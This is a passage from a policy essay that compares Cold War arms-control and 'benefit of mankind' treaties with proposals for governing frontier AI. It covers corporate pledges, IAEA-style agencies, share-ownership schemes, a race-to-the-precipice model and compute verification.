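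More convincing evidence that a treaty constrains a state would come from cases where the state began to want what the treaty prohibited only after signing it. This can happen when a new government takes office or when what the treaty prohibits becomes more valuable. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that a shift to the left or right in a country's executive affected whether it complied with commitments on open capital markets. Internal records can also help if they show that officials dropped a plan for legal reasons. The four regimes offer only a few such cases, and one of the best tests involves the ABM Treaty.

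### Two treaties without a mankind clause

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not dedicate any place or technology to mankind. Both superpowers had tested bombs above ground the year before, and both stopped, so the treaty required them to change their behaviour.

Several things made this change easier. Fallout had become unpopular, and explosions in space were damaging satellites. Each side could detect the other's above-ground tests from a distance. Most importantly, both could keep their weapons and continue testing underground, which the treaty allowed as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders.

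By 1987 another 103 countries had signed, according to a list of arms agreements in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. France and China did not sign, and both went on testing in the atmosphere. This looks like screening, because two states that still wanted such tests stayed out.

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, until a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The preamble mentions mankind only as the victim of a nuclear war. Both governments had a strong reason to accept limits, since a country facing a good missile defence would probably build more missiles to overwhelm it. The large radars and launch sites were also visible to satellites.

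The treaty did not end the arms race. Scoville had hoped that fewer defences would lead to fewer missiles, but the United States often spent the money it saved on offensive weapons. He also noted that arms-control agreements tended to need political support at home, which governments secured by approving new weapons programmes.

In the 1980s the treaty faced the kind of test that the statistical studies examine. President Reagan wanted missile defences in space, but the treaty prohibited developing or testing them. His administration could have withdrawn on six months' notice. Instead, it proposed a "broad interpretation" that would make research and tests in space legal. PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024), a Russian account, describes this as an attempt to justify the programme, and the Soviet Union rejected the new reading.

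The United States also used the treaty against the Soviet Union. In 1988 Reagan's government told its negotiators that it would not conclude new strategic agreements until its complaint about an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was resolved. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. This was the sort of enforcement Downs and his colleagues have in mind, because the violation put at risk new agreements that the Soviet Union wanted.

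The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and the American government wanted a defence against smaller powers. The treaty had lasted 30 years, including several when President Reagan wanted space-based missile defences that it banned. This is some evidence that the treaty constrained the United States, but Reagan's defences were far from ready, so it is hard to know whether he would have deployed them without the treaty.

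### The strongest wording and the fewest members

The Moon Agreement of 1979 contains the strongest mankind wording in space law. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. The parties promise to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. One of the regime's purposes is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries.

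The agreement left the details of that regime to later negotiations and created no equivalent of the International Seabed Authority. Nobody could calculate what a mining company would owe, so a government that hoped to mine would be making an open-ended commitment.

Gabrynowicz counted the ratifications of three treaties in March 1987:

| Treaty | Year | Mankind wording | Ratifications by March 1987 |
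|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Province of all mankind | 86 |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | Common heritage of mankind | 7 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1982 | Common heritage of mankind | 30 |

The Outer Space Treaty had been open for much longer than the Moon Agreement, but the Law of the Sea Convention was newer and still had far more parties. The Convention contained many other things that governments wanted, such as 200-mile zones off their coasts. The Moon Agreement offered much less to make up for the common heritage principle.

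Neither superpower ratified the Moon Agreement, and both objected to common heritage. Gabrynowicz thought the United States was unwise to reject the mankind clauses as hostile to business, because this would help the anti-commercial reading become the accepted one. She wanted the United States to promote a reading that protected private enterprise. The United States later promoted its own principles through the Artemis Accords, which Bird describes as rejecting common heritage.

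Nobody has mined the Moon, but the Moon Agreement is unlikely to be the reason, because it kept out the only states whose behaviour it could have changed. By 1987 only the United States and the Soviet Union had landed spacecraft there, and neither had joined.

### Comparing the regimes

The table scores the four regimes and the three comparators. For atomic energy, it uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 because Eisenhower's offer did not limit what any state could do. The scores are judgements based on the treaties' histories.

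| | Atomic energy | Antarctica | Outer space | Deep seabed | Test ban | ABM Treaty | Moon Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mankind wording | Weak | Weak | Medium | Strong | None | None | Strong |
| Value of the prize at signing | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Shared superpower interest | High | High | High | Low | High | High | Low |
| Ease of checking | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
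| Standing inspectors | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Control of a needed input | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cost of staying outside | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Restraint observed | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | None |

The scores follow these rules:

- Wording scores higher if it is in an operative article and higher still if it covers resources as well as activities.
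- The prize is what a capable state could soon have gained by doing what the treaty prohibits. A bomb was very valuable to a state without one. Seabed minerals get a medium score because governments had high hopes for them in the 1970s but metal prices were falling by 1982.
- Shared interest is high if both superpowers preferred limits on both sides to no limits at all. It is low for the seabed because the United States refused to sign the Convention over its mining rules.
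- Checking is easy if a rival could notice an important violation in time to respond. A mining ship has to stay on the surface for months, whereas a satellite can hide what it carries. Antarctic observers may go anywhere, but *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* finds that regional differences limited how closely later arms treaties could copy the Antarctic system.
- Standing inspectors have to belong to a permanent body, so the national observers in Antarctica do not count.
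- A needed input is something that others can withhold, such as reactor fuel. The seabed scores "partly" because a miner needs a legal title that buyers and banks will accept.
- The cost of staying outside is what a capable state would lose by refusing to join. In Antarctica it would lose the chance of a vote but could still send expeditions. If either superpower had refused the ABM Treaty, its rival would have been free to build defences too.
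- Restraint is how far states departed from what they were doing or seriously planning. The test ban scores high for ending above-ground tests, even though the superpowers kept testing underground.

Treaties with stronger wording did not show more restraint. The two that restrained the superpowers most have no mankind clause, and one of the two with the strongest wording restrained nobody. Restraint matches ease of checking more closely. It was medium or high in all four cases where checking was easy, and ranged from none to medium in the other three. Restraint also matches shared interest fairly well, although it was low in space partly because the superpowers had so little to give up there.

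Seven cases cannot settle what caused the restraint. The table has as many possible causes as treaties, and changing one or two scores could change the pattern. Only the nuclear regime has standing inspectors and full control of an input, so the table cannot separate their effects. The same two superpowers shaped most of these treaties. The table also leaves out agreements governments never reached, such as the Baruch Plan, which would have required far more of governments than any of these treaties.

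The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which is not in the table, is a useful check. Its preamble promises to exclude such weapons "for the sake of all mankind", but the treaty has no system of inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret until defectors exposed the programme. Without a way to check compliance, the treaty's wording did not restrain a superpower that wanted the weapons.

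Inspectors also need powerful states that are willing to act on their findings. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report but cannot punish anyone. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency then confirmed violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

A rule can work better when its enforcers control something violators need. Downs and his colleagues give the example of oil tankers. For more than twenty years, ships discharged far more oil at sea than an international rule allowed. In 1978 governments began requiring special ballast tanks instead. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain one that did not, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance was almost perfect. Nuclear suppliers had a similar hold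 over customers who needed reactor fuel, but nobody controls anything comparable that a country needs to reach Antarctica or launch a satellite.

### What the words did

Even a vague promise can give weaker states grounds for complaint. When Malaysia challenged the Antarctic Treaty, it could appeal to the treaty's own preamble, though it had no station in Antarctica and no means of forcing the consultative parties to act. Those parties kept their votes but made a small concession, largely in response to such criticism. They made their work more accessible, including by letting treaty members without a vote attend meetings.

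Wording can also make an open claim to sovereignty more embarrassing. In its 1980 seabed mining law, for example, the United States disclaimed sovereignty over the ocean floor. Congress could have asserted a claim, as governments had done for centuries with unclaimed land, but it evidently thought the drawbacks of annexation outweighed the benefits. The wording was not the only reason, since an American claim would have encouraged the Soviet Union to make one too.

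The third effect is to give an institution a mandate, as the phrase "common heritage" did for the International Seabed Authority. "Province of all mankind" led to no such body for space. But an institution can have a mandate without the means to carry it out. The Truman Project's *Who Polices the Abyss?* argues that the Authority has neither the budget nor the enforcement capacity to police the seabed.

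### When the prize gains value

The obvious reply is that great powers reinterpret a treaty's words as soon as they want to do something the words forbid. Two examples are Reagan's broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty and the April 2025 US order on seabed mining, which relies on domestic law. China's foreign ministry objected that the order might be inconsistent with international norms, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seabed Mining Order Could Undermine Protections for Antarctica*.

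This reply is mostly right, but reinterpreting a rule still creates difficulties. Reagan's officials had to defend their reading of the ABM Treaty to the Soviet Union, which could use the dispute to resist other agreements. American seabed permits may likewise be worth less to buyers and lenders abroad. A government that had made no promise would face fewer of these difficulties.

Governments also find a promise easiest to keep when its wording allows what they want. American policy on mining the Moon and the deep seabed respects the ban on territorial claims, but the value is in the resources. A company can remove every nodule from a seabed site without its government claiming the ground underneath.

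## What have AI developers and scholars taken from these precedents?

AI developers have mostly borrowed the wording of the mankind clauses, while scholars, diplomats and heads of government have borrowed the institutions, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A few writers have proposed building the promise to benefit all mankind into the AI system's goals. Most of these proposals concern AI that does not exist yet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

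### Pledges to humanity

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", which says that AI far more capable than any human should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In January 2017, AI researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, ended a list of 23 principles with a very similar sentence, adding that the beneficiary should not be "one state or organization".

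Thousands of people endorsed the Asilomar list, but the sentence did not oblige them to do anything in particular, so a researcher at a large company could sign the list and carry on with the same work.

Bostrom also suggested that a company could act on his principle by adopting a "windfall clause", under which shareholders would keep ordinary profits and humanity would receive everything above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. No company has ever earned that much. If one made $1.5 trillion in a year, dividing the excess equally would give each person about $60, far more than the ten cents a year that seabed mining might produce.

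OpenAI's 2018 Charter is more specific than the Asilomar list. In it, the company promises to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) quotes another line from the Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to put someone else's interests first. A trustee's beneficiaries can usually go to court to enforce that duty, but it is hard to see how humanity could enforce a charter on a company's website.

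The Charter's most demanding promise is that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The copy in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, gives a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The nearest Cold War parallel is a rule that could have required seabed miners to sell their technology to a competitor, which governments dropped in 1994. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough to qualify for help, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

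In 2023 OpenAI described this clause as one of several parts of its structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The others included a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit that could override the interests of the business. The cap gave the clause some force by limiting what investors could gain from winning a race.

A restructuring in 2025 ended the cap, although the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had also removed all safety language from its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions from different years and dates the cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to a single promise that AGI will benefit "all of humanity". The previous version had only "humanity", so the promise became slightly broader.

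The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 keep the mission of benefiting all of humanity, but Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they omit the Charter's promise to step aside for another project. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn that promise or only stopped repeating it. OpenAI has continued to make the general promise to benefit humanity, and its *Built for broad benefit* calls building AI "in service of humanity" the company's first commitment.

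### How scholars use nuclear history

Scholars have looked mainly at the nuclear record. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then checked the reference lists of the works selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or dealt only with extending existing law to military uses of AI.

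The works deal with four problems: how societies handle a transformative technology in its early years, how rival states compete over it, what international institutions could do, and how governments should regulate safety at home. Critics often object that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the analogy to help. Hatz accepts many of the differences but finds that authors use the analogy in three ways that don't depend on close similarity.

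Some scholars have borrowed concepts from these precedents. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with features of patent races to model competition over AI. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a developer to release a less mature system sooner. The comparison with nuclear arms races has also led scholars to broadly agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses.

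Scholars also draw warnings from these precedents. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because ideas would leak and a rival would probably be close behind. Boudreaux and colleagues warned, from the example of the Baruch Plan, that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

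The third use of these precedents is to make ambitious ideas respectable. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Emery-Xu and colleagues have since revived the 1946 idea of putting dangerous technology under international control.

The warnings are probably the most useful of the three, because a single failure can expose a weakness in a plan. Precedents for ambitious ideas are less useful. Governments discussed the Baruch Plan and then failed to agree on it, so it makes a similar plan for AI easier to propose but no more likely to succeed. Hatz's review cannot measure how helpful the analogy is overall, because it covers only works that use it.

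### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues proposed an international agency like the IAEA for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict what they could deploy. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory.

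The IAEA has less power than the proposed agency, because it can report a violation but cannot shut down a reactor. An agency able to restrict deployment would be closer to the authority that Acheson and Lilienthal designed in 1946, which would have licensed nuclear work. The proposal also has no counterpart to the IAEA's technical aid, and inspections alone would not spread the benefits of AI.

National leaders took up the idea in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) launched with 22 signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together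 when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed AI oversight body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also favours a body like the IAEA within the United Nations. But the Romanian report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, from DCNews, adds that he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of its link to the UN.

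The call deals with benefits more directly than OpenAI's 2023 proposal did. Its signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but they offer no money for this. They also warn against widening the gap in access to AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The call came from countries that mostly depend on AI developed by others, whereas the United States was the only country with the bomb when it proposed the Baruch Plan.

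Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, has proposed a smaller first step, in which the UN would use existing resources to set up a small AI evaluation unit. He argues that the UN concentrates on how people use AI and has almost no presence where companies build it. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test leading models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance, and he would invite the developers to extend their agreements to the UN unit.

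He thinks developers might accept voluntary inspections because one credible international test would reassure foreign customers and could spare developers a different arrangement with every government. This is a sensible reason to start with voluntary inspections, which require no new treaty.

Accascina's history is less convincing. He writes that the IAEA became possible because Washington and Moscow came to prefer "mutual visibility" to "mutual opacity". But the agency did not inspect either superpower's weapons plants, and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The precedent shows that leading powers will agree to inspections of other countries, but his unit would have to inspect the leading powers themselves.

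Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) also appealed to precedent in the Time article *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples of global risks that people have managed to govern. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In March 2026 an open letter called for an emergency session of the UN General Assembly on AGI, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* addresses shared benefits more explicitly. It proposes a UN framework convention to manage the risks of AGI and distribute its benefits fairly, and asks for a feasibility study of a UN agency. Framework conventions usually state general aims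 and leave the details to later agreements. The Moon Agreement similarly left the details of lunar mining to later agreements, which states never negotiated.

### Chips for Peace

In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe modelled a proposal called "Chips for Peace" on Eisenhower's programme. As Hatz summarises it, participating states would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, at home.
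2. They would share the benefits of AI broadly.
3. They would act together to keep essential inputs from states that did not take part.

The main input is advanced computer chips, which would have roughly the same role as uranium and reactor fuel in nuclear trade. In the 1950s suppliers often handed over nuclear technology first, and they tightened the conditions later, after India's test. O'Keefe's plan would combine help and restrictions from the start, so a government would gain by joining and lose by staying out.

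Hatz notes that plans of this kind rely on a club of technologically advanced states and could deepen global inequality, a criticism also made of the nuclear regime. If the club alone decided who counted as a participant, other countries might see the sharing as a reward for obedience.

### Common heritage or common stock

Wye and Khong argued in 2023 that AI is the common heritage of mankind. Under the seabed version of that principle, no state could own advanced AI, and an international body would manage it for everyone and share its proceeds. This would be a larger demand for AI than for the seabed, because AI models already belong to the companies that trained them, while no company owned the seabed's mineral nodules in 1970.

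Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more private-sector companies develop AGI under government regulation, with ownership spread by letting people and governments around the world buy shares. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model, so his proposal is partly an argument against nationalising the leading companies.

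The shares need not all carry the same voting power. Bostrom gives this example:

| Share class | Votes per share | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that accept a responsible-AI framework |
| C | 1,000 | Key parties from those countries, as founder shares |

His numbers are only illustrative, but under them the people who received the profits could have very little control. If the founders held 1 percent of all shares as Class C and everyone else held Class A, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes.

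Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could buy large stakes, perhaps up to 20 percent each. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell. Bostrom also wants to place some of the company's data centres in other countries, which could seize the equipment as a last resort if the host broke its promise. Few of the Cold War promises to mankind gave the beneficiaries comparable leverage.

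Bostrom prefers shares to a new treaty because property laws are long established and powerful investors would have their own reasons to defend them. A rival government that owned part of the company would also have less to fear from its success and might be less willing to run a dangerous race.

Bostrom tests whether this would be fair by comparing it with an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96, since Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population.

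That is a fairly small improvement on a plan that excludes nearly everyone. People outside the United States who have no savings would receive nothing directly under either plan. Bostrom acknowledges this but says governments and charities could buy shares for them, and taxes on profits would spread the gains further. He accepts that a UN-run project could be more inclusive but doubts that those who now hold power and money would support one.

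Shareholders have a firmer right to dividends than mankind has to seabed royalties, because courts already know how to enforce it. But they have to pay for their shares first, much as a country has to pay for Antarctic research before it gets a vote under the Antarctic Treaty.

### Giving the AI everyone's wishes

All these plans distribute the benefits of AI through companies or governments. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building the shared benefit into the value target, the set of people or values that an AI system is built to serve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he suggested that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's wishes rather than its programmers'. It should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together, and then act where those wishes agreed.

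He wanted partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who programs the AI. If the builders could put in their own values, every other group would have a reason to stop them or build one first. If the AI would serve everyone no matter who built it, groups would gain little by being first. Even people with opposed beliefs might accept the same design, because each could expect a better-informed humanity to agree with them.

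This would not satisfy a government that wanted to rule its neighbours. An AI that also served those neighbours would leave it worse off, so it would still prefer to build its own.

### Why a shared prize could slow a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a similar idea mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the team's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

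Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. That gives the follower a probability of about *s* − *d* of a safe victory worth 1. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

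(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. It can choose more safety when enmity is lower.

An example invented for this report shows what a promise to share might do. Two teams compete for a prize worth 100, and each promises to give the loser 40. If both are certain to keep the promise, the winner ends up with 60 and the loser with 40, a gap of 20. If there is only a 20 percent chance that the winner keeps the promise, the loser can expect 8 and the winner 92, a gap of 84. Enmity is the gap divided by the winner's expected share. The last column assumes that the leader is ahead by 0.2.

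| Chance that the winner pays | Winner expects | Loser expects | Gap | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 73% |
| 20% | 92 | 8 | 84 | 0.91 | 78% |
| No promise | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 80% |

A promise to pay does little to reduce the risk of disaster unless teams are confident it will be kept. If they see a 20 percent chance of payment, the risk falls by only two percentage points. At 50 percent it falls by only seven, while complete confidence halves it. Even a team that was sure to keep its own promise would have reason to race. If it gave its rival only a 20 percent chance of paying, it would expect 60 from winning and 8 from losing, still a gap of 52.

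Sharing also helps less when the teams are close. If neither is ahead, *d* is 0, and any enmity reduces safety to zero in this version of the model, so only zero enmity would remove the incentive to cut corners. A fully inclusive value target is meant to achieve that, but a promise of 40 out of 100 leaves the winner better off even when everyone trusts it.

But each team would have to believe that its rival had really chosen the inclusive target and could build an AI that followed it. A team that trusted its rival's intentions but thought the rival's engineers were careless would still want to finish first.

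## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for large data centres, which outsiders can find and inspect much as they can a reactor or a missile site. It fails for a finished AI model, because anyone who has the file can copy it. It also fails on ownership and timing, since companies already own frontier AI and earn a lot of money from it. The biggest unknown is whether the United States and China fear losing control of AI enough to accept limits on it.

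### A technology that already has owners

States can leave Antarctica, space or the seabed unclaimed, but private companies already own the leading AI models. Declaring AI the common heritage of mankind would therefore mean taking those models from their owners. None of the Cold War clauses took anything from a recognised owner, and even the Antarctic Treaty did not require states to give up their existing claims.

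Atoms for Peace is a closer match, because it also concerned a technology. AI should be cheaper to share than a reactor. But it costs more to share than GPS, because answering each question uses chips and electricity, while another GPS receiver costs the United States nothing.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters to international politics mainly because of weapons. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly classes artificial general intelligence as an information technology and recommends studying how states succeeded or failed in controlling earlier ones.

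Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies that coordinate technologies many people already have, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU is a good model for sharing, since its members reserved an orbital position for every country. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they also name, is an odder choice, because the United States stayed out over its mining rules and governments later had to rewrite them. Its shipping rules suit the argument better, since ships from many countries already used the sea.

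### The money has already arrived

Governments agreed on the Antarctic, space and seabed rules before anyone had earned money from mining in these places. They gave up income they only hoped for, which is easier than giving up income they already had.

Frontier AI already brings in large revenues. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. In late September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a similar figure for OpenAI. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the figures are for revenue, not profit. But a strict limit on frontier AI would cost these companies sales that they are making now.

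Antarctic krill may therefore be a better guide to AI than Antarctic minerals. Governments banned Antarctic mining when nobody was doing it, and the ban has held. But the krill catch was already worth money, and governments could not agree to renew a rule that spread it across different areas.

The bomb also existed before governments tried to control it. In 1946 the United States had it and the Soviet Union did not, so any agreement had to specify who would give up what first. An agreement on AI would have to do the same, since one country would be ahead at the start.

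Timing matters less for promises about the distant future. A company that promises to give away profits above a trillion dollars a year gives up nothing today. It is in much the same position as the governments that renounced lunar territory in 1967.

### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors have something physical to measure. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and give off radiation that instruments can detect at close range. An AI model needs compute, the processing power of specialised chips, but the trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights.

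| | Fissile material | AI chips | Large data centres | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could measure | Weight and isotopes | Number and type | Power use and equipment | The contents of a file they already have |
| Can outsiders detect it? | At close range | With difficulty | Yes, often by satellite | No |
| Can someone copy it? | No | Not without a chip factory | Only by building another | Yes, at almost no cost |
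| Main gap | Secret plants and stores | Smuggling | What the chips are computing | Unknown copies |

The largest data centres would be the easiest to find. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2 as the biggest one operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. A site of this size needs heavy power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, much as they photographed the radars that the ABM Treaty limited.

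Inspectors inside the building could then work out how much computing it was capable of:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed × seconds

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they average 40 percent of that speed. In 90 days they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the owner declared a training run of that size, inspectors could check the declaration against the number of chips, the electricity bill and the chips' records. They could also be fairly confident that the site had not done a run ten times larger.

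They would find it much harder to prove that the owner had declared everything, however small. If their measurements were accurate to within 10 percent, the owner could hide 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which might be enough to train a powerful second model. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plants that separate plutonium, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material.

An operation count also doesn't measure what the model can do. Better training methods let developers get the same result with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 100 units of computing today would take about six in four years, and a limit set today would soon no longer cover it. A developer might also split the work among several smaller sites.

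Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can control the chips. They accept that the supply chain is very concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn think nothing in AI can keep outsiders out the way plutonium and enriched uranium do.

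Other researchers are more hopeful because they expect less from controls on chips. Among the works that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium but argue that governments can still control them more easily than data or algorithms. Baker concludes from the history of nuclear verification that AI verification could become about as manageable if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. This seems right for the largest training runs, but it doesn't show that governments could verify a complete ban.

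The test-ban talks of 1963 faced a similar choice. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many times a year each could inspect the other's territory. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They ended up banning the tests that each could detect from a distance, and both went on testing underground. An AI agreement limited to the largest data centres would be easier to check than a broader one, but developers could carry on their work in smaller ones.

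AI inspections would also expose more secrets than inspections in Antarctica did. The US Navy could leave its sensitive code equipment behind when it sailed to Antarctica, but an AI company cannot run a data centre without its models. Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, also in Hatz's review, found that governments needed a lot of trust to share the more complex technologies, because close cooperation could reveal sensitive information. AI inspections would probably need similar trust, or equipment that could confirm a few facts without showing the inspector everything else.

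### Copies nobody can recall

The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on an ordinary portable drive if each parameter takes one byte. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Anyone who steals a model or downloads a published one can therefore skip training, the stage that compute monitoring is best at detecting.

In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) points out that export controls have historically done far worse with software and data than with physical goods. Sastry and colleagues accept that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Unlike a country that gives away reactor fuel, a company that publishes its weights still has them to use.

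How much this matters depends on how far published models trail the best private ones. If the gap were a year and a company kept a dangerous model to itself, governments would have about a year to repair vulnerable software or prepare hospitals before anyone could download something similar. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if published models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, there will no longer be a small group of companies to control.

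### The missing weapons-grade line

Most power reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, while a weapon typically uses about 90 percent. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched. Inspectors can measure the percentage whatever reason a government gives for needing such uranium.

Nobody has an equivalent number for AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them, and the model's weights are the same in both cases. Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage all at once, but they consider the idea unproven.

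The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this contrast oversimplifies nuclear history. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and Iran has defended its enrichment plants as civilian. On her account, governments had to negotiate that line politically, legally and technically, and they settled for instruments they could agree on even when better ones existed.

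She is right that physics did not settle the politics. But the negotiators had a physical quantity to argue about, and two inspectors who tested the same sample would get much the same result. Negotiators on AI would first have to decide what to measure.

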